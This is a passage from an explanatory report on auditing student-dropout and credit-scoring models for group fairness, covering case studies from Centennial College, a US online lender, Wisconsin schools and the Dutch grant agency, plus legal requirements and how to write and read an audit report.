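| Did not contain 0.05 | 43 | 0 |

The pattern is plausible because a small change can move a gap near the limit across it. However, they chose this comparison after seeing the results, and the 17 verdicts with gaps closest to 0.05 also include all six changes. For the larger language model, they fixed the rule in advance and found a similar pattern. Two of the five verdicts whose intervals contained 0.05 changed, and none of the other 15 did. With a different threshold on the employment task, however, one verdict changed even though its interval, 0.065 to 0.081, excluded the limit.

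The evidence for credit is weaker than the headline result suggests. Three of the six changes were on the mortgage data, and all three disappeared without the "joint" category, which was used for applications whose two applicants differed in sex or ethnicity. No set-up changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule.

Retraining the small neural network from a different random starting point changed 6 of its 60 verdicts, so hardware is probably less of a concern for most lenders than routine retraining. Still, the experiment gives a practical reason to distrust a bare "pass" at 0.049, because the sample already left that verdict uncertain and moving the model to a cheaper server might reverse it.

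### What the credit benchmarks can support

| Data | Period | What the model predicts | Groups audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1973–1975 | Whether a granted loan went bad | Age; gender, unreliably |
| Taiwan | 2005 | Whether a cardholder defaults next month | Age, gender |
| US mortgages | 2017 (New York), 2018 (California) | Whether a lender approves or refuses | Race, ethnicity, sex |
| East African survey | 2016–2018 | Whether someone has a bank account | Gender, location, education, country |

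Like the student datasets, these data are good for testing methods, which does not require the borrowers to resemble today's applicants.

Claims about lending need more evidence. Having a telephone meant something quite different in a German loan file from 1974 than it does now, so a modern lender can't learn anything about its own columns from a gap that disappeared after fixing the telephone column. Only the German and Taiwanese data in the table record repayment, and only for people whom a lender had already accepted. The Taiwanese data are probably best used to compare error rates, with uncertainty intervals, by age or gender among existing customers, because the groups are large and the outcome is actual default.

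The credit benchmarks cannot support any conclusion about disability because none of them records it. Researchers may also overlook disability out of habit. Le Quy and colleagues list the protected attributes of 15 datasets used in fairness research, and disability is not listed for any of them, even OULAD, which records it. The credit audits covered here also do not treat existing debt as a sensitive attribute. When the data include it, they use it to predict default, so they do not test whether a model wrongly refuses people with old debts who would now repay. Testing that would require lenders' own records.

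## Audits of systems in use

An institution's records include columns, thresholds and people that public datasets lack. Auditors rarely get access to these records, and when they do, something is usually missing, most often the finished model or the sensitive attribute.

### Centennial College's risk tiers

McConvey and colleagues did not have Centennial College's production model, so they built a copy from 102,353 student records from 2011 to 2019. Like the college, they used one model for domestic students and another for international students. They tested the copy on 15,461 students. The records had no data on disability or race.

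The paper treats success as the "positive" prediction, so its false positives are students who did not finish although the model predicted they would, and its false negatives are students who finished although the model predicted they would not.

| Group | Missed, domestic | Missed, international | Wrongly predicted not to finish, domestic | Wrongly predicted not to finish, international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
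| Women | 32% | 26% | 10% | 5% |
| Men | 23% | 18% | 17% | 8% |
| 18 or under | 21% | 19% | 18% | 9% |
| 19–20 | 20% | 18% | 21% | 10% |
| 21–25 | 29% | 18% | 10% | 6% |
| 26–30 | 33% | 25% | 9% | 3% |
| 31–35 | 41% | 29% | 7% | 5% |
| 36–40 | 61% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| 41–50 | 53% | 69% | 5% | 2% |

The age gaps are much larger than the gender gaps. Older students at Centennial finish more often, and age is one of the model's inputs, so the model probably gives them high chances of success even when they are struggling. But the paper reports no group sizes or intervals for the age bands. Its figures imply that only about one in twenty international students aged 36 to 40 failed to finish, so the 70% figure may be based on very few people.

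The college acts on risk tiers derived from these predictions. It ranks students by their predicted chance of success and puts the top 50% in a low-risk tier, the next 27% in a medium-risk tier and the bottom 23% in a high-risk tier. Of the students who did not finish, 74% of men and 63% of women were in the high-risk tier. The published completion rates suggest that the test set contained about 1,700 women who did not finish. At the men's rate, about 190 more of these women would have been in the high-risk tier.

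McConvey and colleagues argue that the tiers amplify the gaps in the predictions. For gender, their figures support this only weakly. Before the tiers, the two models together missed roughly 31% of the women and 22% of the men who did not finish, a gap of 9 points. After the tiers, the gap was 10 or 11 points, so most of that gap was already in the predictions.

The evidence on age is harder to use. The paper reports a 94% probability of being in the high-risk tier for students aged 25 or under and 75% for those aged 36 or over. These figures can't be shares of all students, because only 23% of students are in the tier. They also don't fit as shares of the students who did not finish, since the rates for men and women are 74% and 63%.

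The paper also describes the medium-risk tier as badly calibrated because its Brier score is 0.18, against 0.04 for the low-risk tier. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Even a perfectly calibrated prediction of *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*). The medium tier covers probabilities from about 0.39 to 0.80, where perfect calibration would give scores between 0.16 and 0.25, so a score of 0.18 is not a sign of poor calibration.

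A stronger objection is that the "medium risk" tier gives a student with a 40% chance of finishing the same label as one with a 79% chance. Advisers may read the label as a moderate need for help, when it often means that the model can't predict whether the student will finish.

The fixed percentages are also a problem because about 26% of the test students did not finish. Even with a perfect ranking, a tier limited to 23% would leave out roughly one in ten of the non-finishers.

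A joint ranking can also distort comparisons between the domestic and international models. The paper gives a single pair of cut-offs, which suggests that the college ranks both groups together. McConvey and colleagues rebalanced the training data with SMOTE, which inflates predicted risk most where failure is rarest. Full rebalancing would roughly double the predicted odds of failure for domestic students and multiply them by almost six for international students. This may help to explain why, among students who did not finish, international students were 1.12 times as likely as domestic students to be in the high-risk tier. A college can avoid the distortion by recalibrating both models before combining the lists.

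### Comparing a lender's profits across groups

Coots and colleagues studied 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online lending platform made in 2019. The platform gave them the monthly repayments, the interest rates and every variable in its risk model, but not the risk scores. It estimated race with BISG and gender from first names.

They compared the profit on loans to each group, a test that the economist Gary Becker first proposed. Suppose a lender wants to earn 8% on one-year loans and expects 10% of borrowers to repay nothing. It must charge 20% interest, because 0.90 × 1.20 = 1.08. If 9% of the women default, the lender earns 9.2% on their loans (0.91 × 1.20 = 1.092). If 11% of the men default, it earns 6.8% on theirs. The higher profit on women's loans shows that the lender overestimated their risk and charged them too much.

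Real loans have many repayments, so Coots and colleagues used the internal rate of return. This is the annual interest rate at which the total of the repayments, discounted to the start of the loan, equals the amount lent.

| Borrowers | Annual return | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% | 13.4% | 20.2% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% | 10.6% to 12.4% | 19.1% to 20.3% |
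| Men | 8.3% | 11.8% | 19.7% |
| Women | 9.1% | 10.5% | 19.6% |

Women defaulted less often than men but paid almost the same interest. The gap in returns was 0.8 points, and cutting the interest rate by that much would save a borrower about $140 over three years on a typical $9,400 loan. The comparison leaves out 13,493 borrowers whose gender the platform could not infer.

The test assumes that lenders compete and that they don't demand extra profit for taking risks. This lender did demand extra profit for risk, but its target returns were among the highest for Black borrowers and men, so risk aversion should have made their loans more profitable rather than less.

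Differences in how borrowers shop for loans could also produce a profit gap, for example if men accepted only the best offers. Using applications from 2021 to 2023, Coots and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested, and the gaps remained. The estimate comes from a simple regression fitted to people who took loans, so it is weaker evidence than the repayment records.

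A lender could also charge women more because they are less likely to look elsewhere. That would not make the test misleading under US law as Coots and colleagues describe it, because courts accept differences in creditworthiness, but not in bargaining power, as a reason for unequal prices. The test can miss discrimination in approvals, since a lender that refused a random half of its Black applicants and priced loans fairly for the other half would pass.

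To find the cause of the gaps, Coots and colleagues trained their own risk model on the lender's variables, without race or gender. The model underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. This is indirect evidence about the lender's model, but the interest rates are consistent with it. Among borrowers who paid the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

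Adding race and gender to the model corrected its scores. If 10% of women and 12% of men with otherwise identical records default, a model without gender as an input will predict about 11% for both, while a model with it will predict 10% and 12%. The correction barely changed how well the model ranked borrowers overall (the AUC went from 0.665 to 0.667), so an auditor who looked only at overall performance would have missed it.

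Coots and colleagues explain that under US lending law, basing a decision on a protected characteristic is disparate treatment. A neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without a justification in creditworthiness is disparate impact. Leaving gender out may therefore produce an unlawful disparity against women, but including it would also be unlawful.

Coots and colleagues estimate that the correction would help one disadvantaged group and hurt another. It would raise women's approval rate by about 1.5 points, but lower Black applicants' approval rate by about 3 points and raise their interest rates by 0.8 points. Someone who supports the correction because it makes prices match risk has to accept both effects.

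### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012 to estimate each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined its predictions for about 215,000 eighth-grade students, who are mostly 13 or 14. They had the system's actual scores and several years of outcomes.

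The labels separated students fairly well. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. But the scores were too pessimistic for everyone, and more so for white students. Among students with an actual 80% chance of graduating, white students got scores of about 0.35 and non-white students about 0.60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have put white students ahead of non-white students with the same real risk.

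The same was true of disability. Disabled students' scores were closer to their actual graduation rates, but this put them at a disadvantage in a ranking because the system exaggerated other students' risk more. The paper shows the gap only as a pair of curves, so its size is uncertain, but this is the only one of the four audits that covers disability.

Wisconsin's model used race as an input and was still miscalibrated by race. Adding group membership as an input worked in the fintech data, but it may not work elsewhere, so a lender or college has to check each group's calibration afterwards.

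Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the labels helped students. DPI labelled students high-risk if their score plus an error margin of about 0.03 was below 0.785. Students just above and just below that line are nearly identical, so a difference in their graduation rates can be attributed to the label and whatever help followed. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

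| Change of label | Effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be worth having, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The study had so few students near the line that it would usually detect only an effect of about 10 points or more. It also can't show what the label did for students far below the line, who were at the greatest risk. An earlier randomised trial of a warning system in 73 American schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no other measurable benefit.

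Labeling students as high-risk can also do harm that graduation rates don't measure. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, who attended public schools in Milwaukee, objected to the high-risk list: "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them."

Perdomo and colleagues suggest using only facts about schools and districts to choose which students to help. They trained one model on those facts and another that also used individual records, then compared on-time graduation rates among the 11% of students with the lowest scores from each. The rate was 68% with the school and district model and 61% with the model that added individual records.

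They argue that the difference doesn't matter, because help that adds 5 points to a student's chances does as much good at 68% as at 61%. This assumes that help works equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested. The individual model also finds more future dropouts, about 39 per 100 students chosen, compared with 32 for a school-based system. A school-based system would also tend to overlook a struggling student in a successful district, including a disabled student whom the school serves badly. Its main advantage is pointing to things a state can change, such as class sizes and facilities. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

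Wisconsin DPI withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to school districts, it called this a pause while it explored tools that better met schools' needs. In August 2026 the department still said on its website that it was evaluating the system's future.

### Fraud checks on Dutch student grants

From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used a risk score to help choose which students to investigate for grant fraud. Students who lived away from their parents received a larger grant, and some claimed it while living at home. Flagged students were inspected rather than offered help, so the most harmful error was flagging an honest student.

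*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the formula DUO used. DUO gave points for a student's age and distance from their parents, sometimes adjusted them for inconsistencies in the records, and multiplied the total by a factor for type of education. A 19-year-old living 1.5 km from their parents scored 85 × 1.2 = 102 in lower vocational education, which counted as very high risk. The same student at a university scored 85 × 0.8 = 68, which counted as high risk. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that these criteria came from "experience and common sense" without objective justification.

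At first, auditors could not compare students by migration background, because DUO did not record it. Earlier investigations relied on surnames and estimates (Erasmus Magazine, *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, 2024). DUO then sent Statistics Netherlands its records of risk categories, inspections and objections, with each student's citizen number. Statistics Netherlands matched these to its own data on where students and their parents were born. It returned only group counts, rounded to the nearest ten, so the auditors never learned any individual's background.

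Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses the counts to follow the students through the process. The 2019 figure for all recipients is calculated from the published counts.

| Share with a non-European migration background | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All grant recipients | 22.0% | about 39% |
| Rated high or very high risk | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| Selected for a check | 63.2% | 69.1% |

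In 2014, students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high-risk, and 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check. Staff worked through the lists of high-risk students by hand, following instructions that excluded student housing, for example. Among students rated high-risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be chosen. If staff had chosen at random from the high-risk students, the ratio of 6.2 would have been about 2.

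In 2019, the score did not over-select students with a non-European background as a group, partly because the formula gave a zero when the parents' address was unknown, as it was for many migrants. An auditor who examined only the algorithm could have approved it, even though these students were 3.6 times as likely to be selected.

Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but its remit did not include finding out how the manual step produced the disparity. A separate investigation for the ministry reported that in 2010, before the score existed, staff had mainly picked vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

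The auditors could not establish whether any group committed more fraud. Students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found nothing wrong. Since they were 6.2 times as likely to be selected, visits apparently found misuse more often in their group. This is weak evidence that misuse was actually more common among them, because nobody could check whether inspectors judged every group alike, and students who took DUO to court won one case in four. Random samples from 2014 and 2017 could have given a fair estimate of misuse, but they were too small.

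Holstege and colleagues audited flag rates instead of error rates because DUO had established whether the grant was justified for only 3,179 of the 298,882 students they studied. They also tested a method for auditors who have no demographic data. An algorithm repeatedly splits people into clusters to find large differences in flag rates, and the auditor then tests those differences on people who were left out of the clustering.

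Clustering the 2014 data produced three groups, in which 3%, 19% and 50% of students were rated high-risk. An estimated 10%, 17% and 41% of the students in these groups, respectively, had a non-European background. The clustering used the same three columns as DUO's formula, so its finding that young vocational students living near their parents get high scores largely restates the formula. The auditors still needed national statistics to estimate those students' backgrounds.

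The matching exercise is the more useful precedent for a college whose data does not record disability. A statistics office that holds disability or benefit records could give the college group counts without revealing who is disabled. The counts would still omit people whose disability no agency has recorded.

The Dutch audit led the government to apologise and, in November 2024, to announce €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students. The previous month, a court had ruled that evidence from the discriminatory checks was invalid, according to the timeline in Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*. DUO switched to random checks, which also give an auditor unbiased data on misuse. In 2026 a state commission recommended that public bodies stop using data-driven profiling to deliver services, according to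 Cursor's *State Commission*.

### What the auditors could observe

| System | What the auditors had | What they rebuilt or inferred | What they learned about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centennial | Student records, design documents | The model | Nothing on help given or its effects |
| Fintech platform | Loans, prices, repayments, risk variables | The risk score, race and gender | What borrowers paid; the effects of a new model only by simulation |
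| Wisconsin | Actual scores and labels, graduation records | Nothing essential | An uncertain estimate of the label's effect on graduation |
| DUO | Risk scores, selections, results of visits and objections | Migration background, as group counts | Who was inspected, but not what an inspection did to them |

Records of what happened after the predictions mattered more in these audits than access to the real model. The fintech auditors never saw the lender's risk score, but they could use prices and repayments to show which borrowers paid too much for their risk. McConvey and colleagues reconstructed a model in detail, but they can't say whether women left out of the high-risk tier lost anything, because they don't know what advisers did for the men in it.

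Only Perdomo and colleagues estimated whether a flag changed its intended outcome, but they measured the effect of the label, not of the help schools gave flagged students, which varied by school. About a third of Wisconsin's districts did not regularly log in to see the scores.

### Risk of leaving and need for help

Centennial's model predicts which students will not finish, but advisers use it to decide whom to help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* calls the general problem a "proxy-construct mismatch", in which an institution predicts something it records, such as graduation, instead of something it cares about but can't observe directly.

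The mismatch matters because an accurate prediction of the recorded outcome may still do little for the real goal, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues.

Centennial counts students who transfer as unsuccessful, although they may need no help. A student who finishes after a year of illness and debt may have needed a lot of help. A disabled student on an agreed slower timetable could also count as unsuccessful if the college doesn't extend the time allowed.

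Counting transfers as failures can change the result of a fairness audit. Take 100 men and 100 women who did not finish, with 74 of the men and 63 of the women in the high-risk tier, a gap of 11 points. Suppose 40 of the men had happily transferred, and 36 of those were in the tier. That leaves 60 men who needed help, of whom 38, or 63%, were in the tier. If all the women needed help, the gap disappears. Different assumptions could just as easily widen it. Centennial's outcome column doesn't separate transfers from failures, so auditors can't use it to tell which assumptions are right.

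Need for help also differs from the ability to benefit from it. Suppose tutoring would cut one student's risk of leaving from 90% to 88% and another's from 40% to 20%. A model that ranks by risk puts the first student ahead, though tutoring would do ten times as much for the second. To rank students by benefit, a college would have to estimate

P(finishes with help) − P(finishes without help)

for each of them. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same student, and ordinary student records rarely show who was offered help. Better targeting may not be the best use of money either. The same paper cites theoretical work which finds that, when help is very scarce, providing more of it usually does more good than choosing the recipients better.

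The mismatch is smaller in lending, because repayment is close to what a lender cares about. But a borrower who stops paying in the second month costs the lender far more than one who stops in the thirty-fourth, although both count as defaults. The fintech platform accounted for this by basing its prices on the share of the loan it expected to lose.

A college can reduce the mismatch by recording why students leave and what help they received. If it has too few advisers for everyone near the cut-off, it can offer the remaining places by lottery and compare the results of students who were offered a place with those who were not. With enough students, the comparison would show whether help works as well for women, disabled students and students in debt as it does for others.

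## What an audit report should contain and how to read it

Researchers carried out most of the audits described so far and published their methods. Lenders and colleges also test their own models but seldom publish the results, so much of what outsiders know about these tests comes from interviews.

### How lenders test their own models

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how American lenders check for discrimination. They approached more than 100 people, partly through their own contacts, and spoke to nobody from a smaller lender or a state regulator. The study is good evidence of the range of practices in the industry but not of how common each is.

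Everyone interviewed at a lender covered by fair lending law described a team that reviews models for fairness. The team usually starts by rating each model's risk, and models used to decide who gets a loan or at what price get the deepest review. Reviewers check the input columns first. A former regulator described three lists, with green for columns that have a clear link to credit, yellow for those that need more analysis, and red for those that cannot be used in a model. For the riskiest models the team then compares outcomes between groups, often with an adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's.

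If the gap is too large, many firms look for a "less discriminatory algorithm", a model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap. Most do this by removing one column, retraining the model and measuring the gap again. A few build thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original.

Firms differ on how big a gap between groups is acceptable. One compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and calls the model low-risk if the predicted gap between groups is no wider than the past gap. This test is too easy to pass, because a model that gave every borrower their group's average default rate would pass it, even though it could not tell good borrowers from bad ones within a group.

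At many firms, the people who build a model are not allowed to see data on race or ethnicity, or even the results of the fairness test. Firms withhold this information to avoid any suggestion that they built race into the model. One engineer said that after a bad result, the builders were told only that they had to change the model and had to guess how. Some firms now let builders run an automated bias check, but at least one limits the number of runs because unlimited runs would let builders infer the demographic data.

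Participants said that this work exists mainly because American financial regulators examine lenders routinely, without waiting for a complaint. They worried more about these examinations than about lawsuits. The examiners' priorities also limited the work. One engineer said that firms mostly tested credit models by race and sex and had little interest in other protected groups, because "the regulators are fine with what we're doing".

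The audit report is often a memo for the regulator that describes the model, lists its columns, gives its performance and test results, and explains why the firm rejected any fairer alternative. A reader should check how much performance the firm was willing to give up, because a firm that accepts almost no loss can search for alternatives every year and almost never adopt one. Several companies accepted no loss at all, and one participant described modellers who argued that a difference of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

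French firms seem to be at an earlier stage. In spring and autumn 2025, France's financial supervisor held workshops with volunteer banks and insurers. Chhun and colleagues report that these firms were probably among the most advanced, yet their work on fairness was recent and limited. Most collected only gender, age and place of residence, plus health data for some insurance. Nearly all their analyses covered one attribute at a time, so those analyses could not have found a problem specific to, say, young women.

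### What the law requires

Many American and French participants wanted clearer rules. The EU has passed a law requiring tests for bias, but that requirement does not yet apply. The United States has withdrawn part of its own requirement.

Article 10(2)(f) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, harm health and safety, or damage fundamental rights. Article 10(2)(g) requires them to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The wording covers only data, but Chhun and colleagues argue that the duty must extend to what the model does with the data. They are surely right, since people are harmed by the model's refusals and missed flags, not by the data itself.

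The EU AI Act classes credit scoring and some uses in education as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed the Act's timetable because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for both areas now apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By that month, standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A provider that follows a published standard is presumed to comply. Until a standard on bias appears, each provider has to choose its own metric and decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

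The amending regulation also includes the Commission's 2025 proposal to widen the permission to use sensitive data for bias testing. The wider permission already applies, so institutions that meet its conditions can start testing before the duty begins.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system whose purpose is on the Act's list is not excused because a person makes the final decision. The duty would therefore still apply to a college's listed system if an adviser, not the model, decided whom to help. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but never those that profile people, according to the text of Article 6 in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. A model that scores each student's chance of dropping out almost certainly profiles them, so the open question for a college is whether its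 use of the scores is on the list.

In the United States, the argument is about disparate impact, discrimination that needs no intent. Regulation B had recognised it in lending since 1977. An executive order of 23 April 2025 directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement, as NCLC, a consumer-law organisation, explains. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then rewrote Regulation B to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, with effect from 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the bureau adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

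The new rule changes what the bureau will enforce but may not change what the Act means. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act to cover disparate impact, and *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. Claims about home loans can also rely on the Fair Housing Act, which Regulation B does not implement.

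If examinations were the main reason lenders tested their models, many will probably test less now. The interviews took place before the rule became final, so they cannot show whether this has happened. An audit report that claims compliance with Regulation B should give its date, because compliance required more before 21 July 2026 than it does now.

### The four-fifths rule and fixed limits

The best-known fixed limit comes from US hiring guidelines. If a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies have generally treated that as evidence of adverse impact. Lenders adopted the rule for approval rates. It compares rates, although Chhun and colleagues describe it as a limit on how far the number of men who get a loan may exceed the number of women. The four-fifths rule lets the higher rate exceed the lower by up to 25%, since 100 is 25% more than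 80.

The rule is weakest where approval is common. Suppose a lender approves 95% of one group and 90% of another. The ratio is 90/95, or 0.95, which passes easily. But the lender refuses 5% of the first group and 10% of the second, so members of the second group are twice as likely to be refused. If the highest approval rate is *a*, the rule allows refusal rates to differ by a factor of up to

(1 − 0.8*a*) / (1 − *a*)

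| Highest group's approval rate | Lowest approval rate that passes | Refusal rates | Ratio of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 50% and 60% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 64% | 20% and 36% | 1.8 |
| 95% | 76% | 5% and 24% | 4.8 |
| 99% | 79.2% | 1% and 20.8% | 20.8 |

The rule has the opposite fault when selection is rare. Selection rates of 2% and 1.5% fail it, though they differ by only half a percentage point. The rule also doesn't account for chance. If a model selects half of a large group and each member of a group of ten also has a 50% chance of being selected, the small group will still fail the rule about 17% of the time.

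The result can depend on which decision the auditor calls "selection". The invented college in the opening example flagged 32% of disabled students and 22% of others. If selection means not being flagged, the rates are 68% and 78%, and the model passes with a ratio of 0.87. If selection means being offered help, the ratio is 22/32, or 0.69, and the model fails because it offers too little help to students without a disability.

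Fixed limits are still useful because anyone can check them, a regulator can enforce them, and a firm cannot adjust them after seeing its results. Some of Black and colleagues' participants wanted a similar official number for how much predictive performance a firm should give up to narrow a gap. There is some evidence that firms follow official guidance. After the bureau published a paper on estimating race from surnames and addresses, much of the industry adopted the method, despite its known flaws.

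One argument against a fixed limit is that no single number suits every decision. Chhun and colleagues find no scientific basis for a 20% limit, and note that where lenders approve about 95% of consumer-credit applicants, groups are very unlikely to differ by that much. A fixed limit also encourages firms to stop looking once they meet it. A result close to any limit can also easily cross it. Zhang and Chu moved one gap from 0.04999 to 0.0501, past their limit of 0.05, by changing only the computer's arithmetic.

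It is better for each institution to set its own limit, before the test, on the gap in the type of error that does the most harm, and to explain the choice. The institution should report every gap and investigate any that exceeds the limit. A regulator that wants one simple rule for everyone could at least require lenders to compare refusal rates as well as approval rates. In the example with approval rates of 95% and 90%, this would show that one group is refused twice as often as the other, at 10% compared with 5%.

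### The contents of a report

Chhun and colleagues recommend that every fairness analysis report a confidence interval for each metric and the method used to compute it, the variation across training runs if the firm trains the model itself, and the minimum detectable difference for each group that shows no significant gap. Reporting these would improve most published audits of student and credit models, but readers also need to know what the numbers refer to.

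| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the model and harm from each error | A wrong flag may lead to an unneeded phone call or a refused loan |
| Source and date of each attribute | If staff recorded a debt after the student left, the model will seem better at finding debtors than it is |
| Counts and base rates for each group | A rate of 75% may describe three people out of four, and different base rates can produce a gap by themselves |
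| Outcome coding | "Positive" may mean passing or failing, and a "dropout" may have transferred to another college |
| Metric and reason for choosing it | The metrics conflict, so an auditor who tries several can usually find one that looks good |
| Confidence intervals and method | A 10-point gap may be chance, and the simplest method fails for very small groups |
| Variation across training runs | The next version of the same model may have a different gap |
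| Minimum detectable difference | A test that can find only a 30-point gap will miss a 15-point gap most of the time |
| Number of comparisons | About one in 20 comparisons will look significant at the 5% level even if the model is fair |
| Groups left out and why | If a report does not mention disabled borrowers, the lender may have found no gap, had no data or never checked |

A confidence interval shows how much the gap between groups might change if the auditor tested the same model on different people. Repeated training runs show how much it might change if the developer retrained the model and tested it on the same people. Suppose a college's current model has a gap of 4 points, but nine other runs with different random starting points produce gaps from 1 to 12 points. The 4-point figure is correct for the current model, but the gap could easily be much larger in next year's version.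 A college that bought a finished model cannot retrain it, but it can ask the vendor for the gaps from repeated runs.

The auditor should choose the groups, metrics and tests before seeing any results. Zhang and Chu recommend choosing numerical settings in advance too, and they suggest reporting any variation those settings cause separately from sampling uncertainty.

The American memos usefully explain which alternatives the firm considered and why it rejected them, which most academic audits don't do. A college could do the same in a paragraph. If a lower threshold would have found 50 more struggling students but required another adviser, the report should give both figures so readers can see that the college made a choice about money.

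### A specimen report

The college and figures in this example are invented to illustrate the format. The college tested its dropout model on 40,000 students from four entering cohorts, none of whom were in the training data.

- **Purpose:** Advisers phone every flagged student. The most harmful error is to leave a student who later drops out unflagged.
- **Outcome:** A dropout is a student who did not return the following autumn. Students who transferred to another institution do not count as dropouts.
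- **Attributes:** Gender comes from the application form. Debtor status is the balance on 31 October of the first year. Special needs means registration with the disability office by the same date, which the college has recorded only for the latest cohort of 10,000.
- **Metric:** The true positive rate, because the flag brings help. Before the test, the college decided that a gap of 5 percentage points would require action.
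- **Intervals:** 95%, calculated by combining the two groups' Wilson intervals.
- **Comparisons:** Three, all planned in advance.
- **Left out:** Students with both debts and special needs (fewer than ten), and part-time students, whom the model does not score.

| Group | Students | Dropped out | Dropouts flagged | Gap in points (95% interval) | Gap across ten training runs | Minimum detectable difference |
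|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 22,000 | 4,840 (22%) | 73.5% | −2.5 (−4.2 to −0.8) | −3 to −1 | 2 |
| Men | 18,000 | 5,040 (28%) | 76.0% | | | |
| Debtors | 4,000 | 2,000 (50%) | 88.0% | +16.6 (14.8 to 18.3) | +15 to +19 | 3 |
| No debts | 36,000 | 7,880 (22%) | 71.4% | | | |
| Special needs | 60 | 20 (33%) | 65.0% | −9.8 (−31.6 to +7.2) | −20 to 0 | 27 |
| None recorded | 9,940 | 2,450 (25%) | 74.8% | | | |

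Each gap is the first group's rate minus the second's. A full report would include a second table for false positive rates, showing which groups get the most unneeded calls.

### Wording the conclusions

A reader should compare each gap's interval with zero and with the limit, which here is 5 points in either direction. If the whole interval lies beyond the limit, the gap is large enough to need action. If the whole interval lies within the limit, the gap is too small to matter by the college's standard, even if the interval excludes zero. If the interval crosses the limit, it is unclear whether the gap is large enough to need action.

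| Result | Correct conclusion | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gap | "The model flagged 88% of dropouts with debts and 71% of those without, a gap of 17 points (95% interval 15 to 18). This exceeds our 5-point limit." | "The model is biased against debtors." |
| Gap too small to matter | "The model flagged a slightly smaller share of female than male dropouts. The gap is probably real, but it is between 1 and 4 points, below our limit." | "The audit found significant gender bias." |
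| Group too small to judge | "The model flagged 13 of 20 dropouts with special needs. Their true rate could be 32 points below other students' or 7 points above, so we cannot say whether the model serves them equally well." | "There was no significant difference, so the model is fair to students with special needs." |

The misreading of the debtor result identifies the wrong group as harmed. A flag brings help at this college, and the model misses 29% of dropouts without debts but only 12% of those with debts, probably because it relies heavily on the debtor column. The table alone cannot prove this cause, so the college should investigate before changing the model. A ratio test would not have prompted an investigation, because the model catches 71.4% of dropouts without debts and 88% of those with debts, a ratio of 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule.

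The gender result shows that a statistically significant gap is not necessarily important. The comparison includes nearly 10,000 dropouts, so the test can detect very small gaps. Deciding that a gap is too small to matter is still a judgement. If the model flagged female dropouts at the same rate as male dropouts, it would flag about 121 more women over the four cohorts, or about 30 a year. A reader who thinks that is too many to miss can argue for a lower limit only because the report states the limit and the counts.

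Reading "no significant difference" as "fair" is the most serious of these mistakes. A significance test checks whether the data are clearly inconsistent with no gap, and with only 20 dropouts, almost no result would be. If the model's true rate were 10 points lower for students with special needs, this audit would find a significant gap only about 15% of the time. To claim that a model treats two groups about equally, an auditor needs an interval that lies entirely within the limit, as it does for gender.

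The 65% estimate is a reason to collect more data and check the missed cases by hand, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model fails students with special needs.

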